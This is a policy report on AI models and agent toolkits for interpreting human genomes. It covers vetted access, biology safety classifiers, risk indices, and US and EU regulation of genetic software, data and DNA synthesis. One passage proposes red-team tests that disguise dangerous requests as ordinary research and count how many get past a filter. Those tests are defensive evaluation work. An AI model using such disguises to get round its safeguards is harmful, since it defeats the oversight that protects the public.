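| Countries | US organisations only in September, with expansion planned | US only in April, worldwide since September |

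OpenAI lists genomics and sequencing analysis among GPT-Rosalind's uses, but it does not reserve all such work for vetted customers. Its Rosalind Workbench, which includes workflows for checking the quality of sequencing data, can be used without access to the model. OpenAI also offers a free research plugin that works with its ordinary models, much as Anthropic offers Claude Science. Those ordinary models also have biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says these safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and OpenAI offers less restricted access to select institutions.

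### Who vetting leaves out

Patients' families cannot apply for GPT-Rosalind, because applicants must represent an organisation. A small genetics clinic could apply, but it would need a business agreement with OpenAI, a verified administrator and formal controls against misuse. Applicants must also do research, and a clinic that diagnoses patients may not do any. OpenAI also forbids customers to build the model into products for outside users, so a testing company could not offer it to patients as a service.

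The terms for academic users also favour rich countries. OpenAI's academic plan accepts only laboratories at US universities, so a university laboratory in Nigeria would have to qualify as an ordinary business customer. *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted Anthropic plan whose stated eligibility rule has no such limit, but a lead researcher at an academic or nonprofit institution has to apply. Poorer countries particularly need better interpretation because the databases often represent their populations poorly. Hospitals outside the United States also have reason to be wary after the June suspension, when a decision in Washington removed a model they might have been using for patients.

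For variant interpretation, these groups probably lose only a modest amount at present. Talos is free, and the o3 Deep Research study used a general-purpose model that is now well behind the best. Since August, families and small clinics have also been able to ask Fable many clinical questions. The loss is greater for someone who already has a diagnosis and wants to find a treatment, because molecular design remains restricted.

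Vetting institutions can also fail to exclude dangerous users. On paper, the scientists in the five cases that Anthropic reported in September might look like better applicants than the parent of a sick child. Still, vetting makes it harder for users to hide who they are. For clinical work, a less demanding process might admit a small clinic after checking a doctor's licence. That check would be a poor safeguard for virology, but variant interpretation offers much less scope for misuse.

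### How to tell whether the line is in the right place

Anthropic could show that its boundary is well placed by publishing false positive and false negative rates for each kind of request. For false positives, Adiniaev and colleagues propose that auditors measure fallbacks and interrupted answers whenever a company releases or updates a model, as they already do for wrong answers. Such an audit should report variant interpretation separately, because requests from genetics clinics make up a tiny share of the total, and the overall rate could look excellent even if the classifier diverted most of them.

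Misuse that a filter misses is harder to measure, because real attempts are rare and an absence of attacks could mean that the filter works or that nobody tried. Testers can write dangerous requests, disguise them as ordinary research and count how many get through. Independent specialists could do this under confidentiality and publish only the totals. A useful test for genomics would pair similar requests, such as one to analyze a patient's variants and one for help making a virus more harmful. A good filter would allow nearly all of the first kind and block nearly all of the second.

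How much a block achieves depends on the gap between the main model and its fallback, which neither error rate measures. Doctors could measure that gap for medical users by comparing the two models' answers to the same diverted questions, without knowing which model wrote which. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 did no better than Opus 5, partly because its own safeguards sent biology tasks to Opus. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%, against 29.0% for Opus 5. The test covers science in general rather than medicine, but these scores suggest that a diverted user lost more in September than in August, even though fewer users were diverted.

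The two models also need to be compared on dangerous tasks. If Opus gave an attacker nearly as much help as Fable, diverting the request to Opus would achieve little, and Opus would need stronger safeguards. If Fable gave far more help than Opus in virology but no more in interpreting human variants, Anthropic would have good reason to keep virology restricted and to state that variant interpretation is permitted.

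## Should open-access biology toolkits for AI agents be restricted?

Toolkits that only interpret human genomes should probably stay open. Restricting them would burden patients and small laboratories and do very little to prevent a biological attack. The case for limits is much stronger for models that design genetic material or predict how a pathogen will behave. Some of the best-known toolkits give an AI agent access to both interpretation and design, so a sensible rule would have to apply to individual tools rather than whole toolkits.

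### What the toolkits do

ClawBio is a free library of skills for AI agents. A skill is a text file of instructions for one analysis, often with a short program that does the calculation. ClawBio's PharmGx Reporter takes the file that customers download from a consumer test such as 23andMe, reads 31 positions across 12 genes and reports what they imply for 51 drugs. It applies guidelines from an expert group, the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium, as fixed rules, so the same file should always produce the same recommendations. ClawBio's developer, Manuel Corpas, says the report takes less than a second.

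Stanford University's Biomni, whose code is public, leaves more of the decisions to the agent. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative AI for Biosciences* how it combines a language model with more than 25 biomedical tools. It can search for the gene behind a disease, plan gene-editing experiments and suggest new uses for existing drugs, all with little human input.

OpenAI offers two free plugins for its coding agent, Codex. One is a research plugin that connects the agent to more than 50 biology tools, public databases and collections of papers, including sources on human genetics. The other handles sequencing data. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) includes a demonstration in which the sequencing plugin reviewed tumour DNA from blood samples and narrowed the results to one mutation in the cancer gene KRAS. The research plugin then looked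 up drugs that target that mutation. Any Codex user can install both plugins, but only vetted customers can run them with the GPT-Rosalind model. That restriction seems to have made little difference for genomics at first, since an earlier GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6% on GeneBench, OpenAI's test of long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology, and the public GPT-5.5 scored 20.4%.

Anthropic released Claude Science, its research workbench, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) cites Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist who studies how thousands of inherited variants together affect the risk of a brain tumour. Francis said some analyses took about a tenth of the time with the app, and his group checked its results independently.

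The BioNeMo Agent Toolkit (NVIDIA, 2026) lets an AI agent turn raw sequencing data into a ranked list of variants. One program aligns the reads and calls the variants, a genomic language model scores them, and the agent picks out those most relevant to disease.

Claude Science and the BioNeMo toolkit can also help design DNA and proteins. Claude Science uses BioNeMo's skills to run Evo 2, which can write DNA as well as score it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude also used Claude Science to run open-source models and design small proteins that bind to chosen targets, as many drugs do. In one mode, Anthropic gave it up to 12,500 hours on high-end processors, far more than a hobbyist could afford. But computing costs tend to fall, and in September 2026 Anthropic released faster code for more than 30 open biology models.

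| Toolkit | Use in genomics | Who can use it | Stated protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBio | Drug-response reports; checks on the ancestry mix of a dataset | Anyone | Runs on the user's machine; keeps an audit log |
| OpenAI plugins | Searching for evidence; checking sequencing data | Any Codex user | Records where results came from |
| Claude Science | Genomic analysis and database searches | Paying Claude customers | Asks before using new computing resources; a second agent checks results |
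| BioNeMo Agent Toolkit | Raw reads to ranked variants | Anyone | Controlled environment for running code |

These protections mostly concern accuracy, privacy and computer security. The four toolkits' developers describe no built-in check for biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic can rely on the safeguards in their language models, such as Fable 5's biology classifier. NVIDIA says its toolkit works with any agent, which would include one running on a downloaded language model. In that case, no company would see the user's requests.

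### The case for openness

Openness makes results easier to reproduce. Corpas points out that a chatbot conversation is a poor way to show a colleague how a figure was produced. ClawBio saves the commands, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of the data with each analysis, so another laboratory can run it again. A fixed program is also safer than a language model's memory for tasks like predicting drug response. Claude and GPT-5.4, for example, got many of their drug predictions wrong for the writer with bipolar disorder. Fixed rules would prevent mistakes in applying the guidelines, but a person's response can still differ from what the guidelines predict. A report based on 31 positions would also miss a rare variant elsewhere in the same genes.

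Privacy is a strong argument for tools that run locally. Many hospitals and biobanks cannot send genomes to an outside company, and recent thefts and leaks give them good reason not to. ClawBio does its calculations on the user's machine, and Corpas says that no genomic data leaves it. But if the agent runs on a company's servers and reads the finished drug report, the company receives those results. Claude Science can likewise leave a large dataset on the hospital's own computers, but it sends Claude whatever context each step needs.

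Free tools also matter most to people with the fewest alternatives. ClawBio's licence lets anyone use and change the software at no cost. A university laboratory in Nigeria that does not qualify for OpenAI's academic plan could download it and adapt it to the local population. According to Corpas, about 86% of participants in studies that link variants to traits are of European ancestry. One ClawBio skill scores a dataset from 0 to 100 on how well it represents the world's populations. In a demonstration, it gave a set of 50 samples a score of 76 and warned that Europeans were overrepresented at 44%. A laboratory could use the score to avoid relying on a dataset that is poorly suited to its patients, although the score does not correct the imbalance.

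Geneticists already know more about these models because outsiders can test them. Ye and colleagues, for example, found that AlphaGenome is weak on some disease variants. If only the developer can run a model, everyone else has to trust the developer's choice of tests. Openness also lets researchers build on each other's work. Of the 1,196 biological AI models in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 253 adapt an existing model, and 58 of those start from one family of open protein models, ESM-2. Universities produce most of the models in the database, and they seldom have the money to train large models from scratch.

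Sceptics add that nobody has shown biological tools do harm. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues called the research on the subject nascent and often speculative. That judgement is out of date for language models but still holds for clinical toolkits, which none of the later trials tested.

Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, accept that the risks need managing, but argue that the term "dual-use" leads policymakers to focus on limiting how much safety rules reduce the benefits, instead of actively pursuing those benefits. They want governments to pay for AI research on problems that companies neglect, such as treatments for extremely rare diseases. They also suggest that governments test models centrally, so that each university group does not have to work out how to assess biological risk. Central testing would especially help developers of variant interpretation tools,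 who are unlikely to have a biosecurity expert on the team.

### The case for limits

A developer can't take back an open release, as Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe points out in the slides for a January seminar (Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). A company that restricts too much can loosen its restrictions later, as Anthropic did in August when it narrowed Fable 5's filter. When the possible harm is very large, this difference is a good reason to delay a release until someone has tested the model. It is a weak reason to delay ClawBio's drug report, because it is hard to think of a discovery about 31 well-studied positions that would make the developer want to withdraw it.

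Biological tools used to be hard to operate, which kept many people from misusing them. Zakaria warns against relying on that difficulty, because the risk changes when someone connects a tool to an AI system that can plan and repeat the work. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center identifies lower barriers as the most immediate danger and lists open-source biological tools, alongside language models, as a cause. But in RAND's tests, agents often failed after a single error in handling data.

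Toolkits exist to prevent such errors. NVIDIA says a general-purpose agent can struggle to choose a tool, give it the right input and interpret the output, and that its toolkit makes agents more accurate and more likely to finish their tasks. If this is true for drug discovery, it is probably also true for someone who uses the same design tools to do harm. This is the best argument for treating toolkits as a separate risk from the models they connect, but nobody has measured the effect on dangerous tasks. General-purpose agents are also getting better at writing their own connecting code, so the advantage of a toolkit may shrink.

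Existing policy ideas may also miss the most dangerous tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible, not just make known ones easier. It notes that reporting rules for chatbots often apply only above a certain amount of computing power, on the assumption that more computing power means more capability. Such a threshold would suit biology models poorly. According to Epoch AI's figures, their largest training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest runs for general models, and many useful biology models are tiny by comparison.

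An August 2026 RAND report sets out nine strategies and calls for protecting biological tools and datasets as well as controls on the leading AI companies, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Axios notes that these tools and datasets also contribute to much of the current progress in medicine.

### How many tools are open, and how many are dangerous?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives figures that come up often in this debate. It states that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential, that 61.5% of these are fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards.

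The first set of figures comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The team found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team rated 13 of the 57 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case assessment). So "61.5% of dangerous tools" means eight tools out of 13, and a different judgement on one of them would have moved the figure by almost eight percentage points.

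The rating also measures more than danger, because it combines each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. Of two equally capable tools, the one that anyone can download would therefore tend to get the worse rating. This is reasonable for deciding which tools to examine first, since a tool that nobody can obtain is not an urgent problem. But it means that the high share of open tools in the Red group is partly a result of the scoring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers of riskier tools were apparently neither more nor less likely to restrict access.

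None of the index's eight categories covers the interpretation of human variants. The categories include the design of proteins, genomes and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), and predictions about pathogens and how they interact with their hosts. A genomic language model might fall under genome design, but outsiders can't check because the index does not name the rated tools, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Withholding the names is sensible, since a public list would direct people to the most dangerous tools, but it means that nobody can use the 23% figure as evidence against a program like Talos or AlphaMissense.

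The 3% figure probably comes from an earlier Epoch AI dataset. Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that fewer than 3% of just over 360 models had safeguards such as filtered training data, refusals or access controls. In Epoch AI's newer database, which covers models released since September 2024, 3.2% of models have safeguards, or about 38. More than half of those 38 are general language models such as Claude and GPT. Nearly all the general language models in the database have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

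Epoch AI counted only safeguards that developers had documented and did not assess whether they work. Staff checked every reported safeguard by hand but relied mostly on AI to read the papers, so the count is more likely to omit real safeguards than to include false ones. The database has no category for clinical variant interpretation either. Many of its models design small drug-like molecules or improve proteins for industry, and some of these may not need safeguards. Neither dataset publicly reports the share of high-risk models that have safeguards, which would be more informative.

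The tools are also less open than some commentators suggest. Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23% of the models in its database. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the safety report, argues instead that most biological AI tools already have open weights, which makes meaningful restrictions nearly impossible. Epoch AI also found that 58% of the models provide the code needed to run them and 46% share their training data. Many small models would be cheap to retrain from public code and data, so closed weights don't always keep a model out of reach. Still, the developers of most models in the database have not released the weights, a step they could not reverse.

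### What 130 experts said

Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues interviewed 130 people from industry (43), universities (41), government (29) and policy organisations (17). Some worked for companies that make DNA to order or sell software for screening those orders. About 76% of interviewees said they were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology, and 74% called for new or clearer governance.

Concern about misuse was highest among the policy specialists (94%) and the academics (83%), and the overall figure implies that about two-thirds of the people from industry and government shared it. But the team chose people who already worked on or near biosecurity, and asked them to name problems, including emerging risks or concerns they anticipated and gaps in existing tools and rules. A random sample of geneticists, asked neutral questions, might well have been less worried.

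Some of the published percentages also conflict. The team reports that 47% of all interviewees, or about 61 people, were sceptical of current DNA screening tools, but also that 91.8% of those concerned about AI misuse thought screening inadequate, which would be about 90 people. The error does not directly affect the 76% and 74% figures, but it is a reason to treat those as approximate.

We cannot tell from the interviews whether experts would restrict a toolkit like ClawBio, because the guiding questions did not cover open release or human genomics. An expert could want new governance and still think that a program for reading patients' genomes should be free to download. The academics also asked for safeguards that cause little friction and do not flag obviously legitimate work, such as an order from an authorised Ebola researcher.

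### Controlling data, access or outputs

Several proposals would restrict only the data that could make a biological AI model dangerous. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Science* for controls on a small, high-risk portion of biological data (*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*). A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much each type could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, with stricter controls at each higher level. The scheme covers pathogens, so it would leave human variant databases such as ClinVar and gnomAD as open as they are now. Human genetic data needs protection for a different reason, privacy, which is why programmes such as All of Us already restrict access.

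Restricting access to data is a promising form of control. Epoch AI judges that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than computing power does. Pathogen data also seems to matter to a fairly small part of the field. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, the main database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. (Other databases contain pathogen data too, so the true share is higher.) Existing public data has already spread, so controls would work best on new, unpublished experimental results. Such controls would slow down vaccine developers and public health laboratories, which need these results quickly during an outbreak, but would have almost no effect on patients with genetic diseases.

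Managed access limits who can use the model instead. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, proposes basing access on how risky the tool is and what kind of access the user would get, while balancing security against fair access. One of its main ideas is to let people use a tool through a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights and monitors for misuse. This could widen access, since users would not need expensive hardware.

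Managed access suits design tools better than clinical ones. A scientist who designs an enzyme through a developer's interface reveals a research idea, which is usually acceptable. A hospital that interprets genomes this way has to send patients' variants to an outside company, so the monitoring that protects the public from misuse would weaken patients' privacy. Managed access would also prevent less harm with clinical tools than with design tools.

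Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, as the developers of Evo 2 did with human viruses. The open version of the protein model ESM3 omits certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences. Excluding human viruses takes little away from Evo 2's use in human genetics, because the model can still learn from the DNA of humans and related species. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers have since partly reversed Evo 2's exclusion, although the resulting model had only modest ability.

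Evo 2 has more potential for misuse than AlphaGenome, but its release terms are looser. Evo 2 can write DNA as well as make predictions, and it is open source. AlphaGenome only makes predictions, and Google DeepMind offers it through a programming interface and limits the free Atlas website to academic research. Google's terms probably have more to do with commercial interests and AlphaGenome's lack of clinical approval than with fear of weapons. They would not stop a malicious academic, but they could exclude a hospital that wants to use the predictions for patients.

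The Atlas suggests a useful compromise, because it gives geneticists a model's predictions without the model itself. A developer worried about a model like Evo 2 could publish the model's scores for every single-letter change in human DNA and keep the weights under managed access. Nobody could use that table to generate a sequence or assess a virus. If hospitals could download the whole table, they would not need to reveal which variants their patients carry.

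A table of scores for single-letter changes would not cover the many possible insertions, deletions and combinations of variants. Outside researchers could check the scores against known variants, but they could not examine how the model works or adapt it to other problems. It is also too late to release only a table for Evo 2, whose weights are already public. But if a future model turned out to be dangerous in testing, releasing only the table would preserve most of the benefit to patients with rare diseases.

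The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may weaken limits on individual tools, so it recommends more safeguards in the language model, in the software that runs the agent, and at later points such as DNA synthesis screening.

### Could a rule spare interpretation tools?

An exemption for "interpretation" would have to cover only human DNA. A model that uses a virus's sequence to predict how easily it spreads is also interpreting a genome, and it is one of the kinds of tool that biosecurity specialists worry about most. According to RAND, some Red tools can, for example, predict mutations that help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

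A developer's stated purpose would also be an unreliable test. Lu and Lewis describe a 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery team showed that a model it had built to find medicines could propose more than 40,000 highly toxic molecules. A rule should therefore depend on what a model can do, and two properties would settle most cases: whether it can write new sequences, and whether it can predict the traits of pathogens.

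| Tool | Writes new sequences? | Predicts pathogen traits? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBio's drug-response report | No | No | Open |
| AlphaMissense | No | No | Open |
| Evo 2 | Yes | Developers tried to prevent this for human viruses | Independent tests before release |
| A model that predicts how well a virus spreads | No | Yes | Managed access if tests show real ability |

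Most clinical tools, including Talos and DiagAI, would easily pass both tests. General models like Evo 2 are harder cases, because anyone who downloads the weights can use them both to score variants and to write DNA sequences. An exemption couldn't be limited to scoring, so a regulator would have to judge such a model by its riskier ability.

These checks need not burden small developers much. RAND is building a calculator that will estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards after a developer enters the model's features and release plans. RAND stresses that the result will not certify that a model is safe. But the calculator could let the developer of a variant-ranking program establish in a few minutes that the program needs no further review, which would leave experts more time for the few models that do.

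Toolkits are harder to classify than models because their contents vary. The BioNeMo toolkit, for example, includes both variant ranking and protein design. If a regulator restricted the whole toolkit, geneticists would lose useful programs because of components they may never open. A better rule would apply to each component, so that anyone could install the variant tools but would need approval to connect to a high-risk design model. Claude Science could work similarly, since it already asks the user's permission before it reaches new computing resources. Its users also have accounts, so Anthropic could require verification for particular tools.

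ClawBio could not enforce such a restriction. Anyone can write a new skill for it as a text file, and other programmers had made 159 copies of the project by the time it had 785 stars on GitHub. A regulator who approved ClawBio today would not have reviewed the skills people add next month. Open projects like this have to be controlled through the models and data that their skills use. If a dangerous design model is available only to vetted users, a skill that explains how to run it is of little use to anyone else. Removing the skill would achieve little if the model is free to download, because a capable agent could probably work from the model's documentation.

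Researchers could measure how much the toolkits themselves matter by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a toolkit, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous design work and real solved cases for variant interpretation. If a toolkit greatly improved the design work, its developer would have a good reason to vet users before giving them access to the components that helped. Restricting a toolkit that mainly helped the agent find the right variant would harm patients without making anyone safer. RAND has already built much of what the design tests would need, and any hospital with a few hundred solved cases could supply the cases for variant interpretation.

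## Which laws and official rules apply, and what do they leave uncovered?

The law covers the laboratory that sequences a genome much better than the software that interprets it. An American can buy their own sequence, run a free AI toolkit on it and act on the results without any regulator having checked the toolkit. Rules on dangerous biology hardly affect variant interpretation, because they mostly concern orders for synthetic DNA and the largest AI models. They also leave out privately funded buyers of DNA and most specialist biology models.

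### Medical tests and software

In the United States, a laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes needs a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Inspectors check its staff, its procedures and the accuracy of its measurements. CLIA does not require the laboratory to prove that it has correctly interpreted what a result means for the patient's health. A laboratory that correctly finds a variant and then wrongly calls it pathogenic may have met every technical requirement.

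The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried to add such a check in May 2024 by issuing a rule that treated laboratory-developed tests as devices. These are tests that a single laboratory creates and uses, as MedTech Dive explains. Most clinical genome sequencing in the United States fits that description. Laboratory groups sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025. The FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations on 19 September (FDA, 2025).

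The FDA is probably in a weaker position now than it was under "enforcement discretion", its old practice of claiming authority over these tests but seldom using it. CLP (2025), a magazine for laboratory professionals, describes the rule's removal as a return to that practice. But the Texas court found that the FDA had exceeded its authority, and the agency did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). If the FDA tried to regulate such tests again without a new law, laboratories could cite that ruling.

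AABB, an association for blood and transfusion medicine, had opposed the rule because of its cost to laboratories and its possible effects on innovation and patient care. The objection has some force in genetics, where laboratories update their analysis whenever researchers link another gene to a disease, and federal review of each update could delay diagnoses. However, a laboratory can offer a test in-house without meeting the FDA requirements that apply to a company selling much the same test to hospitals as a kit, and patients have no easy way to tell which kind they are getting.

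The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, exempts diagnostic software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The first, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not process a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decision and let that professional check the reasons for its advice.

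A variant caller probably fails the first condition, because it processes a sequencer's output. A program that starts from a finished list of variants and shows a geneticist the evidence behind its ranking is more likely to qualify for the exemption. It is less likely to qualify if it shows only a neural network's score, because the geneticist can't trace how the network produced it. Programs for patients and caregivers generally count as devices, according to a summary by the training provider CITI Program.

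The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The agency's commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. But Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI and that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment. Developers of variant-interpretation agents therefore have to work out for themselves how rules written for ordinary software apply to a system that may take different steps each time it runs.

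The European Union's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics covers both tests and software. Human genetic tests fall in the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess them before sale. Many older tests have until the end of 2028 to comply. Hospitals may make and use their own tests and variant-ranking software under lighter conditions, but they may not transfer them to another legal entity under this exemption. The restriction stops hospitals from becoming unregulated manufacturers, but it makes it harder to share tools for rare diseases, which few companies have a commercial reason to develop.

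### Genetic data

Other laws govern who may hold the resulting data and how they may use it. The main American protection against genetic discrimination is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA). It bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums. It also bars employers with at least 15 workers from using this information in decisions about staff and, with few exceptions, from asking for it. The secret tests at BNSF would now clearly break this law.

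GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A life insurer may ask an applicant about genetic results in most states, and an applicant who conceals them risks losing the policy. Florida bans all three kinds of insurer from using genetic results to deny coverage or set premiums. A broader national law in Canada forbids companies to demand genetic results as a condition of a contract.

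Privacy law has a similar gap. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. It usually does not cover a company that sells sequencing directly to consumers, or an AI company whose customer uploads a genome. In those cases, how well the law protects the customer's genome depends on where the customer lives and what the company promised. Some states have genetic privacy laws that require consent for various uses, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises.

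The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats genetic data as a special category, which organisations may process only on a specific legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent, medical care or certain kinds of research. The regulation still covers data with the name removed if someone could reasonably identify the person again. It also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Relatives' rights are less clear. If each relative could veto the use of a patient's genome, any one of them could block the patient's diagnosis.

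A US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 is meant to keep hostile governments from obtaining Americans' data in bulk. It bans or restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies tied to them, access to large sets of sensitive data. For human genomes, the threshold is data on more than 100 Americans within 12 months. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or has no names attached, and even if the people concerned consent.

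A hospital that uses AI agents would risk breaking this rule if it sent 150 patients' genomes to a model hosted by a Chinese company. Downloading the same model and running it on the hospital's own computers would avoid the transfer. The rule has exemptions, including one for federally funded research. Its supporters can reasonably argue that nobody can take back a genome once a foreign government has it. But the rule makes privately funded research into very rare diseases harder, because the only other known patient may live in China.

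In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) warned scientists who use genomes from its controlled-access archives that a generative AI model can reveal parts of its training data. These scientists generally may not share a model trained on the genomes with anyone without approval, or keep it after the project ends. This protects the people who gave their DNA, but it prevents the open release of such models. If the best data on poorly represented populations is in controlled archives, the policy could make free models less accurate for patients from those populations. Models that only score variants probably reveal less of their training data than models that generate sequences, so NIH could reasonably ask for a test of how much a model reveals instead of treating every generative model alike.

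### Orders for synthetic DNA

The rules on DNA synthesis do not affect people who only read and interpret genomes. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American screening began as a voluntary practice after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. In 2009, synthesis companies formed a consortium to set common safeguards.

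NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal funds for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use.

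The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Ordinary genetics laboratories will also have to comply, such as when they order DNA to test what a patient's variant does in cells.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Science, quotes scientists who generally welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but saw weaknesses in it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers newly sold machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure whether NIST would get the money for the work it must do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to add heavily to the workload of institutions' biosafety officers.

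The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who use their own money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would close most of this gap by applying to every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill.

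The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Suppliers would have to check sequences and customers, and auditors would send them disguised test orders at random. Suppliers would also have a confidential way to detect orders split among several companies. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could skip the customer check. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 and an individual up to $500,000.

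An open letter in June 2026 urged Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organise the letter. The full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), concedes that evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but argues that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. The letter also asks suppliers to keep records of all orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. The Senate bill as introduced contains no general duty to keep such records.

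One objection to a universal rule is that large companies might shape it to burden smaller rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this kind of regulatory capture among the main policy challenges. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help prevent it and points out that several screening tools are free. But software is only part of the cost, because someone has to investigate each flagged order. Gronvall observes that screening also can't stop a person who alters existing DNA instead of ordering it. The case for covering private buyers is still strong, because under the present policy a supplier that checks a university's order may not check an anonymous company's, and because screening places almost no burden on patients, unlike limits on genome software.

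Congress has not passed the Senate bill or H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and still in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI hopes that sponsors will merge them into one bill and that the next Congress will pass it early. NTI also wants the law to cover American suppliers' foreign customers. Hopkins suggests that even a domestic rule could have effects abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep selling in the United States.

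### General-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists help with biological weapons as one of them. Open models above the threshold are not exempt from these duties.

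California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers of these models must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

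These thresholds miss specialist biology models. A standard estimate of training effort multiplies six by the number of parameters (weights) and by the amount of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

The computing power used to train Evo 2 is less than a quarter of the European threshold and about one forty-fifth of California's. Evo 2 would probably fall outside these laws even if it were larger, because it works only with genetic sequences and the laws cover models that can do many kinds of task. A lower threshold would therefore bring in many ordinary chatbots before it reached the biology models that worry specialists. A rule based on tested abilities would fit better, but regulators would need biologists to run the tests.

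In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked AI companies to let the federal government examine powerful models before release, and his administration completed the details in August. The framework probably exempts American models with downloadable weights. Ramkumar (2026) reported the exemption in The Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, citing people familiar with the matter. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Its exact wording and limits are unknown because the White House had still not released the official text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*.

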